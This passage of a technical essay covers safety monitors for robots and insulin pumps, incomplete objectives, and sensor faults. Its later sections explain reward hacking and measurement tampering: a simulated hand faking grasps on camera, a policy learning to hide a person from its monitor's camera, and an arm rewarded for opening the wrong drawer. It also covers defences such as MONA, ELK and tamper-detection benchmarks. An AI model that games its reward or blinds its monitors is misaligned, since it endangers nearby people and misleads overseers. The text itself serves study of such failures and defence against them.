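Both penalties are functions of a state s. In a simulated grid, s contains the whole environment, but a robot in a kitchen has to construct s from its sensors. If s records only that the mug is on the shelf, then a mug 1 cm from the edge and a mug 20 cm from the edge are the same state, and R, Q and the penalties have the same values for both. Random auxiliary goals do not help, because their rewards also depend only on s. These methods can protect a vase that no rule mentions, but only if s includes the vase.

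Scale is another obstacle, because Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is not feasible beyond such small worlds. Ten objects that can each be in 20 places already have about 10¹³ arrangements and 10²⁶ pairs. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, so it should scale better. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's value functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. It uses conformal methods, as the calibration in the rice experiment does, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee can cover only outcomes that someone recognises and records, so it would miss the falling mug if nobody connected the fall with the robot.

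A designer could turn a penalty into an STL rule by treating it as a computed signal d and limiting its value, as in G_[0,60](d ≤ 0.1). Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because a strict limit on irreversible change would forbid making an omelette, however much someone wanted one.

### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that a robot which fully optimises an incomplete objective can leave a person worse off without limit. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that the person cares about, and the person's utility U increases with each one. A function C, which also increases with each attribute, represents limited resources, and the robot can reach only states where C ≤ 0. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

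Let T be how tidy a kitchen is and W how securely the objects in it stand. The person's utility is T + W, but the robot's objective is T alone. Limited resources mean that e^T + e^W ≤ 2. Both T and W start at zero. The table shows the most secure arrangement possible at each level of tidiness.

| T | W | T + W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.60 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

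Each further gain in tidiness requires a larger loss of security than the last. As long as W is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed time to raise T. So if the process settles on a final state, W is at its minimum. If that minimum is −10, the person's final utility is about −9.3.

The general theorem holds under these conditions:

- U, C and the proxy are continuous, and each strictly increases with every attribute it depends on.
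- The robot eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy value it can reach.
- For every level u, the set of reachable states with a utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Utility then eventually falls to u or below, for any u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can fully optimise without forcing utility down in this way.

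### When the omission is in the constraint

An STL prohibition is a constraint, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not examine constraints that omit attributes. The kitchen example shows what changes.

| The robot maximises | Constraint | Result | T + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| T + W | T ≥ 0 | T = 0, W = 0 | 0 |
| T | None | T = 0.69, W = −10 | −9.3 |
| T | T ≤ 0.5 | T = 0.5, W at most −1.05 | At most −0.55 |
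| T | W ≥ −0.2 | T = 0.17, W = −0.2 | −0.03 |

In the first row, the constraint omits W and no harm results. A constraint only removes options, so leaving W out of it gives the robot no reason to lower W. The incentive to lower W comes from an objective that omits it, so the theorem does not extend to cases where only the constraint omits W.

When both omit W, as in the third row, the constraint reduces the loss that optimisation forces on the person, but it does not limit the loss that may occur, because the robot can let W fall to −10 and still have T = 0.5. A constraint on W prevents nearly all the damage, but it requires a signal for W.

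The size of this risk depends on how the policy was trained. A policy that imitates people will leave mugs on edges about as often as they did, and its own mistakes will add to that. One trained to tidy as fast as possible may learn to skip careful placement because it takes a second longer.

If a controller maximises the robustness of a formula instead of only keeping it positive, the formula becomes the objective and the theorem's main argument applies again. The theorem requires an objective that strictly increases with each attribute, and robustness does not, because it is the minimum of several margins. But the robot can lower W slightly and use the freed resources to raise all the margins at once, which raises their minimum. If the robot settles on a final state, W again ends at its lowest value.

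A constraint can also redirect harm. Suppose a robot can carry the cup over the laptop in 4 seconds, over a power strip in 5, or around both in 7. Without a constraint, a robot that minimises time passes over the laptop. If the language model lists the laptop but omits the power strip, the shield blocks the first route and the robot takes the second. The constraint has then replaced the risk of an expensive wet laptop with the risk of water on a live power strip, which could kill someone.

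Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for an incomplete objective, one of which is to hold all omitted attributes constant so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown, and cite relative reachability as an early attempt.

Attributes added to the objective must also be given the right values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward can cause severe misalignment even if its only error is a small bonus for reaching a useful intermediate step. Suppose a kitchen robot can serve about one meal an hour and earns 100 points for each, but by mistake also earns 5 points for every minute it holds a knife. Serving meals earns it fewer than 2 points a minute, so it scores higher by standing still with the knife.

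The other remedy is for a person to inspect the world at regular intervals and correct the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough between inspections, and pursues the attributes that currently matter most. They assume that the person sees the whole state at each inspection. In the kitchen, someone who checks every minute has four chances to notice the mug before it falls, but must recognise that a mug standing still on a shelf is already a problem.

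## Glucose sensors that read too low

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. Many wear a system that doses insulin automatically. Unlike the robot that leaves a mug near the edge of a shelf, this system measures the quantity most likely to do harm, and researchers have written temporal logic rules about glucose levels. Those rules depend on readings from a disposable sensor that can be wrong for days.

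### How the dose is set

A thin sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, and software converts the measurement into an estimate of blood glucose. An algorithm uses this estimate to choose a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The loop typically repeats every five minutes.

Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, tested a controller that computes

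r = K_p(g − 100) + K_i I + K_d D − γ·IOB.

Here g is the glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 100 is the target. I is the sum of all past differences from the target, D is the latest rate of change, and the K's and γ are tuning constants. IOB ("insulin on board") is the insulin already delivered that has yet to act. The pump delivers insulin at rate r, limited to between zero and a set maximum.

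Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death within hours, and the pump cannot remove insulin once it is under the skin. Too little insulin damages the kidneys, eyes and nerves over years, and can much sooner cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

### Rules about true glucose

Let b be the true blood glucose and g the sensor reading. Cameron and colleagues wrote six requirements about b in metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and has the same "always" and "eventually" operators and the same notion of robustness. They searched for simulated nights that violated these requirements. In the table, times are in minutes after 7 pm, and u is the controller's insulin rate.

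| Requirement | Worst night found |
|---|---|
| G_[100,700](b ≥ 70) | Holds; b falls to about 75 |
| G_[100,700](b ≤ 350) | Violated; b reaches 472 |
| G_[100,700](b ≤ 90 → u = 0) | Violated |
| G_[600,700](b ≤ 200) | Holds; b is 180 at waking |
| ¬F_[200,600] G_[0,180](b ≥ 240) | Violated |
| ¬F_[200,600] G_[0,150](b ≤ 70) | Holds; b stays at or below 85 for 150 minutes |

The fifth requirement says that glucose must not stay at 240 or above for three hours, which can lead to ketoacidosis.

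The patient was a set of equations with ten state variables. A search program, S-TaLiRo, looked for the lowest robustness by varying nearly 130 inputs, including the size of dinner, the insulin the patient took for it, and an error of up to 20 mg/dL in either direction at every sensor reading. The program found the night with a glucose of 472 in under five seconds. For each of the three requirements that held, it searched for almost an hour and found no violation. That is encouraging but does not prove that none exists. The controller was only an illustration, and Cameron and colleagues expected better tuning to improve the results. *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system* (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) later ran the same kind of search on unmodified control software and used the violations to propose changes to it.

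Outside the simulator, a device on someone's arm has only g, so its monitor can miss violations of the third requirement. If b is 85 and the sensor reads 20 too high, the controller receives 105, which is above its target, and may deliver insulin. Doing so would violate the rule about b. A monitor on the device would report no violation, because it applies the same rule to g, and the rule's condition isn't met when g is above 90.

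### A monitor that runs beside the controller

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, designed a monitor that could run on the device. It checks each command from the controller against twelve STL rules before the pump carries it out. Two of them are

G((g > target ∧ IOB < β₁) → ¬stop) and G(g < β₂ → stop),

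where "stop" means that the command is to deliver no insulin. The first forbids stopping while glucose is high and little insulin is on board, and the second requires stopping when glucose is too low. Software learned thresholds such as β₁ and β₂ for each patient from simulated runs in which something went wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on 20 virtual patients in two simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova. One of the two controllers was OpenAPS, open-source software for dosing insulin. Each of the 17,640 runs simulated about 12 hours without meals or exercise. In each run, they injected a fault into the control software, for example by freezing a variable or setting the controller's glucose value to its maximum. Between a third and two fifths of the runs became hazardous. The table gives the F₁ score for predicting those hazards, where 1 is perfect.

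| Monitor | Glucosym | UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| General medical limits | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Forecast from a patient model | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| STL rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| STL rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The best monitor warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average. When it also corrected the commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. Its corrections were crude, cutting insulin to zero if glucose was heading too low and delivering a fixed maximum if it was heading too high. Zhou and colleagues add that a system with only an insulin pump has limited means of recovery because it cannot raise glucose.

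These are strong results for faults in the controller, but the tests assumed correct sensor data, so the monitor still had the right glucose value when a fault corrupted the controller's copy. A faulty sensor gives the monitor and the controller the same wrong value. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave sensor faults to separate checks, such as redundant sensors or programs that look for sudden changes in the readings.

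### The margin when the sensor reads 60 too low

A sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too low raises the effective limit of the rule G(g ≤ 250) from 250 to 310. When the true glucose is 260, the sensor reads 200, so the monitor computes a margin of +50 although the true margin is −10. The table adds a rule against low glucose, G(g ≥ 70).

| True glucose | Reading | Margin below 250, computed | Margin below 250, true | Margin above 70, computed | Margin above 70, true |
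|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 190 | 130 | −10 | 50 |
| 160 | 100 | 150 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 260 | 200 | 50 | −10 | 130 | 190 |
| 310 | 250 | 0 | −60 | 180 | 240 |

The same sensor therefore hides real highs and reports false lows. The false lows are the worse problem for a shield. If β₂ is 70 and the sensor reads below 70 when the true glucose is 120, the rule g < β₂ → stop requires the pump to deliver nothing. A controller that correctly kept dosing would violate the rule, and a shield would overrule it.

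The fault is hard to notice because the term I in the controller's dose formula keeps growing or shrinking until the reading settles at the target. With this sensor, a reading of 100 means a true glucose of 160, so if the readings stay at 100 all night, the patient's glucose stays at 160. Over several days, the pump's log might show that the patient was using less insulin than usual, but exercise can have the same effect.

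Rules about the rate of change do not help much either, because a constant error does not affect the difference between readings. A program that looks for sudden changes would detect a drop of 60 mg/dL between two readings, but it would probably miss a drift of 60 mg/dL over two hours, which is 2.5 mg/dL per reading. It could not detect an error that has been constant since the patient put the sensor on.

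A monitor that allows for a bounded offset, like the one Finkbeiner and colleagues describe, would return "inconclusive" at a reading of 200 if the stated bound were more than 50. With a smaller bound, it would wrongly report that the limit holds.

Single errors of this size are normal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) requires more than 87% of readings from a new class of glucose sensor to be within 20% of the blood value. Above 180 mg/dL, more than 99% must be within 40%. A reading of 200 mg/dL for a true value of 260 is 23% too low, so a sensor can meet both requirements and still occasionally make this error. One bad reading has little effect on the dose if the next is right, but an error that lasts for the life of the sensor can affect every dose for ten days or more.

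### Pressure and a production fault

Sleeping on the arm with the sensor can cause a false low. The pressure squeezes the tissue and reduces its blood supply, so less glucose arrives while nearby cells keep using it. Glucose then falls around the sensor but not in the rest of the body. The sensor may correctly measure glucose in the fluid around it, and the error comes from treating that reading as a measure of blood glucose. Engineers call the effect pressure-induced sensor attenuation. A research project led by Cameron, described on CPS-VO, a website for research on software-controlled physical systems, includes sensor attenuation among the disturbances that a controller should withstand.

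The reading recovers when the sleeper turns over, but in the meantime the pump may have withheld insulin that the person needed. A designer could limit this with a rule about the pump instead of the sensor:

G(F_[0,120](u > 0)).

The rule requires some insulin at least every two hours, whatever the sensor reads. But obeying it when glucose really is low would be dangerous, so a violation should wake the person for a blood test, not automatically restart the pump.

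A manufacturing fault can also make a sensor read too low, and rolling off the sensor doesn't fix it. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors after internal tests showed that they might give incorrect low readings. It traced the problem to one of several production lines and said it had resolved the cause. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used. According to itsrecalled, a website that reposts recall records, the cause was a manufacturing problem that may lead to carbon build-up in the sensor.

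Worldwide, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the problem. Fifty-seven of the adverse events and none of the deaths were in the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, on 4 February.

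These reports describe harm associated with the fault, but they do not establish that a sensor caused any particular death or that automated dosing was involved. The FDA describes the danger in terms of human decisions, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping or delaying insulin. It also includes instructions for people who use the sensors with a connected insulin device, where a controller that receives a false low reading can skip or delay insulin without a human decision.

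Tightening the limit to g ≤ 190 would catch every true value above 250 even if the sensor read 60 too low, but with an accurate sensor the alarm would go off at 191, which many people with diabetes reach after a meal. The next faulty sensor may instead read too high. In July 2024, Abbott issued a correction for some Libre 3 sensors from three lots that might read too high, which could lead people to take insulin they did not need (Abbott, 2024).

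### Ketoacidosis at near-normal glucose

Even a perfect glucose sensor does not measure ketones, which cause diabetic ketoacidosis, one of the main dangers of diabetes. When the body has too little insulin, it breaks down fat for energy and produces ketones, which make the blood acidic as they build up. Ketoacidosis can develop within hours and can be fatal. Abbott, citing US government figures, says that it leads to about four times as many hospital admissions as low glucose does.

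A lack of insulin usually raises glucose too, which is why Cameron and colleagues could use three hours above 240 as a warning sign. But glucose can stay near normal even when there is too little insulin to keep ketones from building up. This can happen with SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. It can also happen when someone eats very little, for instance during an illness, because less glucose enters the blood.

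An automated controller may add to the problem. It doses insulin according to glucose, so if a drug or an empty stomach keeps glucose down, it delivers less insulin, and ketones can rise further.

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 180 all night on two nights. The ketone level is 0.3 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) on one night and climbs to 3.2 on the other. If the glucose readings and the pump's log are the same on both nights, all the rules above give the same verdicts. The rule g ≤ 250 holds with a margin of 70 each time.

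A rule about insulin on board (IOB) could catch some cases, because the pump's log would show very little insulin delivered. But software calculates IOB from that log, so if the tube leaks, the calculation includes insulin that never reached the body and IOB is too high. Rising glucose readings would usually reveal the leak, unless the sensor also read too low.

Continuous ketone readings, the missing signal, have recently become available. On 25 August 2026 the FDA authorised Abbott's Libre Duo 10 Day, the first wearable device to monitor both glucose and ketones continuously. It measures both every minute in the fluid under the skin and can send an alert when ketones reach a concerning level. In six clinical studies with more than 600 participants, the device identified raised ketones before ketoacidosis began. Europe had approved two versions of the sensor in May.

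With a ketone signal k, a designer can write

G(g ≤ 250 ∧ k ≤ 1.5),

where the limit of 1.5 mmol/L is only illustrative. On the second night the ketone margin is 1.5 − 3.2 = −1.7, so the rule is violated even though glucose is within its limit.

The ketone signal also has errors. The FDA sets percentages for the accuracy of glucose readings but judges overall ketone accuracy case by case. It adds two fixed limits. Under one, no ketone reading in the clinical study may be below 0.6 when the blood value is above 3.0, but a reading of 0.7 would not break this limit. Abbott (2026) warns that its urgent alarm may miss some ketone levels above 3.0. It also says that about 16% of sensors on adults and 31% on children may not last the full ten days, and a sensor gives no alarms after it fails.

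As of August, Abbott planned to start selling the device in the United States later in 2026 and expected it to work with two automated insulin systems by the end of the year. Connections to systems from three other companies were due in 2027.

It is less clear what a shield should do with k. Someone with high ketones and normal glucose generally needs both insulin and carbohydrate, but the pump can supply only insulin. If a shield raised the dose on its own, it could replace ketoacidosis with dangerously low glucose. Alerting the patient or a carer is safer, and the FDA says ketone readings should always be interpreted together with glucose and symptoms.

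### Three sensors with the same fault

Zhou and colleagues mention redundant sensors as a defence against faulty readings. If a patient wears one on each arm, a monitor can check

G(|g₁ − g₂| ≤ 30).

Comparing sensors on both arms works well for detecting pressure errors, because few people lie on both arms at once. When one reading falls by 60 and the other doesn't, the rule is violated by 30. The monitor still can't identify which sensor is wrong. With a third sensor, it could use the middle of the three readings, which is wrong only if at least two sensors are wrong.

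A fault in production that affects both sensors undermines this. If both read 60 too low, g₁ − g₂ is zero and the rule holds with a margin of 30, the maximum. Two sound sensors whose readings differ slightly get a lower margin.

Suppose one in a hundred boxes of sensors comes from a bad batch, and half the sensors in such a box read 60 too low. These numbers are invented because Abbott has not said what share of its sensors were faulty.

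| What the monitor uses | Chance of a reading 60 too low |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 200 |
| Middle value of three sensors with independent faults | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Middle value of three sensors from the same box | 1 in 200 |

Three sensors from the same box are no better than one. In a bad box, two or more of the three are faulty half the time, the same as the chance that a single sensor is faulty. The figure of 1 in 13,000 holds only if the three faults are independent, and here they share a cause, the bad box.

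Sensors from different production lines would avoid this, and sensors from different manufacturers would be better still. Even those might share other weaknesses. For example, if two brands use similar chemistry, the same medicine could push both readings in the same direction. The ketone sensor cannot check the glucose sensor next to it, because the two measure different substances and sit under the same patch of skin.

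The serial number can identify a suspect sensor when the readings can't. Abbott set up a website where patients can enter the number, and an app that already has it could look it up and switch off automatic dosing. But nobody can list the bad serial numbers until someone has found the fault, and by November 2025 about half of the affected American sensors had already been used or had expired.

Before that, the best check is a different kind of measurement. Both Abbott and the FDA tell patients to use a blood glucose meter, which tests a drop of blood from the finger, when readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. Someone whose glucose is 160 while the sensor reads 100 may well have no symptoms and no reason to doubt the reading, so the test has to be routine. Let f be 1 when the patient has just done a test and 0 otherwise, and let m be the result. The rule

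G(f ≤ 0.5 ∨ |g − m| ≤ 30)

compares the two. If the meter is accurate to within 15%, it shows at least 136 when the true glucose is 160. That is 36 more than the sensor's 100, so a single test is enough to expose the fault. A sound sensor and a sound meter can also differ by more than 30 if they err in opposite directions, so some alarms will only lead to a second test.

If the patient never does a test, f stays at 0 and the rule is vacuously satisfied. Adding G(F_[0,720](f ≥ 0.5)) would require a test at least every 12 hours. This would limit how long a faulty sensor could go unnoticed, but it would also bring back some of the finger-pricking that these sensors were designed to replace.

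## A robot that changes what its camera sees

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it on video. The hand's own movements produced the misleading picture, whereas an insulin pump has no influence over a faulty glucose sensor.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the result briefly and gives no figure for how often it happened. The training method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run at the same time:

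1. People watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the clip that comes closer to the goal.
2. A neural network learns to predict rewards that explain these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.

The network assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If R₁ is higher by 2, P is 88%. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, people choose each about half the time, and the totals that fit their choices best are equal. So the training maximised a prediction of what people would approve of on video. No term measured whether the hand held anything, and hovering in front of an object takes much less skill than grasping it.

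OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the single viewpoint, so a second camera might also have worked. The experiment used no STL monitor, but the same failure can occur when a policy is trained on the robustness of a formula.

### Two ways to raise robustness

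In the equal-readings argument, x included the state of the sensors. Here it helps to separate the two:

y = h(x, s).

Now x is the state of the world that the rule is about, such as where people are. The sensor state s covers the camera's position, calibration and cleanliness, and anything that blocks its view. A robot's actions can change both. If training rewards high robustness, it reinforces whatever improves the readings. The robot may have kept its distance from a person, which changes x, or its camera may have lost sight of them, which changes s. (The simulated vehicle that stayed on the hot plate did not touch its camera.)

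A camera can lose its view by accident, for example when steam fogs the lens. The task can also block the view, as when a robot has to carry a large box past its own camera. Or training may have favoured movements that block the view because they scored higher. A single recording may look the same in all three cases. If blocking becomes more common during training, but only when the reward depends on the camera, that is evidence for the third explanation.

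A shield that only filters actions does not change the policy, so it creates no pressure of this kind unless the policy learns while the shield is running. Suppose a robot's route is 3 m long and passes close to a person for 1 m. At 0.6 m/s the trip takes 5 seconds, but if the shield slows the robot to 0.25 m/s near the person, it takes 7.3 seconds. If the load in the gripper hides the person from the camera, the shield does not slow the robot, and the trip takes 5 seconds again. Learning from trip times therefore favors holding the load that way, even if the reward does not include robustness.

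### A hidden person reported at five metres

Suppose the monitor checks the wrist formula, G_[0,60](d ≥ 0.5 ∨ v ≤ 0.25), and the software reports the sensor's maximum range of 5 m whenever it detects nobody. A person stands 0.3 m from a wrist moving at 0.6 m/s.

| What the robot does | d as reported (m) | v (m/s) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Slows down | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
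| Stops | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Carries on, with the person hidden from the camera | 5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

When the person is hidden, the wrist formula is vacuously satisfied, as the rule about sharp objects was when the classifier mislabelled a knife. The score of 4.5 does not reveal the problem because an empty room gives the same score.

The size of the number matters once a policy trains on it. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. Under such training, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each outcome by exp(reward/β) and then rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this known result.

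Suppose that, when a person comes this close, the original policy continues in 50% of cases, slows down in 49% and happens to hide the person in 1%. The reward is the robustness at that moment, and β is 1.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 50% | 22% |
| Slows down | 49% | 28% |
| Carries on with the person hidden | 1% | 49% |

After training, the rule holds in 78% of cases in the monitor's results, up from 50%, but when checked against true distances it holds in 28%, down from 49%.

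A designer could cap the reward at 0.05, so that hiding the person from the camera earns no more than slowing down. Hiding would then stay at about 1%. But most robots are also rewarded for finishing quickly, and a robot that hides the person can keep its speed.

### Counting "unknown" as "near"

To fix this, the software can report d = 0 whenever it cannot confirm that the space around the wrist is free of people. At 0.6 m/s, hiding the person then gives a robustness of −0.35, which is worse than the −0.2 for continuing with the person in view. With the same training as before, the share of cases in which the robot hides someone falls from 1% to 0.8%.

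For this to work, the software has to distinguish empty space from space the camera cannot see. A depth camera helps because it measures the distance to the nearest surface, and everything behind that surface is out of view.

The lost output depends on how often the view is blocked in ordinary work. Suppose an arm picks up an object every 10 seconds, and its forearm hides part of the space around the wrist for 1.5 of those seconds. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s while the view is blocked, that part of the movement takes 3.6 seconds, so each cycle takes 12.1 seconds and the arm handles 17% fewer objects. A rule that required a complete stop would halt the arm 360 times an hour, or might halt it permanently, because a stationary forearm keeps blocking the view.

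Brief detector failures add to this. At ten images a second, a detector that fails on 1% of images would slow the arm 360 times an hour. Slowing the arm only after three failures in a row would reduce that to about once every 28 hours if the failures were independent, but in practice they tend to come in bunches, for instance when the light is poor. Waiting also lets the wrist travel up to 18 cm at 0.6 m/s after the last good image.

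### A robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues study a recent case in robot control similar to the 2017 result, except that nothing blocked the camera. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight images of an attempt to estimate the probability that the robot has followed the instruction. For comparison, they trained other policies using the simulator's record of whether the correct drawer was open. They then tested the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

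| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's scores raised the policy's success rate but almost tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed the problem.

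Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good. When it compared one success and one failure by the original policy in simulation, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. In most failures the robot made hardly any progress and received a low score, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Training favours outcomes that score higher than the ones they replace, so it replaced some low-scoring failures with successes and others with openings of the wrong drawer.

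Luo and colleagues corrected the reward by redrawing the images with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place. The redrawn images did not show the wrong drawer open, so opening it earned no reward. This method requires redrawing the scene, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real camera.

The comparison with true completion is also the right way to test whether a robot has learned to block its camera. It shows that the reward caused the increase in the rate of wrong drawers, because the same training with a correct reward left that rate almost unchanged.

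### Causal diagrams of tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for all other variables. Solid arrows show which variables can influence others, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

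They write an observation as a function of the world's state and a second variable that sets how the observation depends on that state, the same form as y = h(x, s). Tampering means pushing the second variable outside its intended range. Turning a camera may keep the variable within that range, but taping a picture to the lens does not.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. For a robot that trains on robustness, there are two such paths:

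- action → x → reading → robustness
- action → s → reading → robustness

An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing may depend on another, so the diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. If the robot cannot affect s, the second path disappears and tampering cannot be an instrumental goal, however capable the robot is.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent that depends on the same observations as its reward has some reason to keep them accurate. A robot that covers its only camera can no longer find the cup it has to pick up. If the monitor has its own camera, the robot can block that camera and still see the cup. Giving the monitor a separate camera can therefore increase the robot's incentive to tamper, unless the robot can't reach that camera.

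One of their proposed solutions bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. If a robot saw someone at 0.3 m a moment before its load blocked the view, its model of the room should still place that person nearby, and the rule would use the remembered position. But the agent's beliefs contain only information from its past observations and actions, so this does not help with someone who walks up after the view is blocked. The solution also requires a reward function that maps the agent's beliefs to rewards correctly.

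*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive by limiting how far ahead rewards count in training. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated grid should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. Each block earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent earns more by pushing a block in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole, provided this takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

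Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but an agent trained with MONA did not. Under MONA, each action earned only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action would be later. The overseer gave no approval for blocking the camera, and the agent got no credit for the points that blocking it would bring later.

MONA works only against tampering that takes several steps, and it may reduce performance because the agent cannot learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems. In a robot, the number of steps that tampering takes depends on how long each step is. A policy that issues one command at a time needs many steps to move a load in front of a camera, but a policy that plans a second of movement as a single action might need only one step.

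### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a thought experiment in which a diamond lies in a guarded building called the SmartVault. An AI model predicts what the building's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others leave the cameras showing a diamond that is no longer there.

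People who choose the sequence with the best predicted video cannot tell whether the diamond will actually stay or only appear to. The model may be able to distinguish the two cases, because predicting the video accurately can require it to represent that someone has interfered with a camera. The aim in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is to distinguish predictions of the first kind from predictions of the second.

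In the wax experiment, colour images carried little information about heat. Here, by contrast, the robot's internal model may well represent the fact that its arm is in front of the camera, even if the monitor receives only d = 5. The difficulty is extracting that fact as a signal that a formula can use.

Training a model to answer questions such as "is anyone near the wrist?" by rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that it will answer honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee this, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that reports what it believes gives the same answers, and gets the same reward, as one that reports what the people checking it would conclude, as long as those people are always right.

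When a sensor fails, an honest system can give a different answer from one that predicts its checkers' conclusions. In an example adapted from Friedl and colleagues, a wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. An honest system that knows about the jam estimates the wind from other measurements. The system that predicts its checkers' conclusions answers "no wind" if the checkers rely on the gauge.

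The theorem rules out only certainty, so such training may still usually produce honest answers. It also does not rule out methods that examine the inside of the network instead of its answers.

### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested several methods of that kind in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they may all be positive even though the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these fake positives from real ones without access to the true answers for the untrusted examples.

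| Examples | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs that simulate a diamond in a vault | Three properties of the vault's contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Instructions for rewriting a text | Three features of the rewritten text | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
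| Programs with tests | Whether each test passes | The simple baselines did better than the new methods |

The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true answers. For the diamond programs, none of the four methods comes close to the ceiling according to the paper's text, but all four do according to its summary table, so that result is hard to judge.

The method that performed best on the stories and the rewritten texts looks for evidence of tampering. It starts with a network trained to predict the measurements, then finds a pattern in the network's internal values that separates examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. The hope is that the same pattern appears when tampering succeeds completely and all the measurements agree.

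On a robot, this would mean learning from cases where the camera lost a person but a second sensor still detected them. That only works if such cases exist, and two of the four collections contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. Roger and colleagues also created the tampering themselves instead of training an AI until it tampered. These results don't show how well the methods would work on a robot's camera images.

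### Adding a rule about the camera's health

A designer can also monitor the camera directly. Let q be the share of the camera's view that is clear, as estimated by software. The rule

G_[0,60]((d ≥ 0.5 ∧ q ≥ 0.9) ∨ v ≤ 0.25)

lets the wrist move fast only if nobody is near and the view is clear. The next table again has a person at 0.3 m and a wrist speed of 0.6 m/s.

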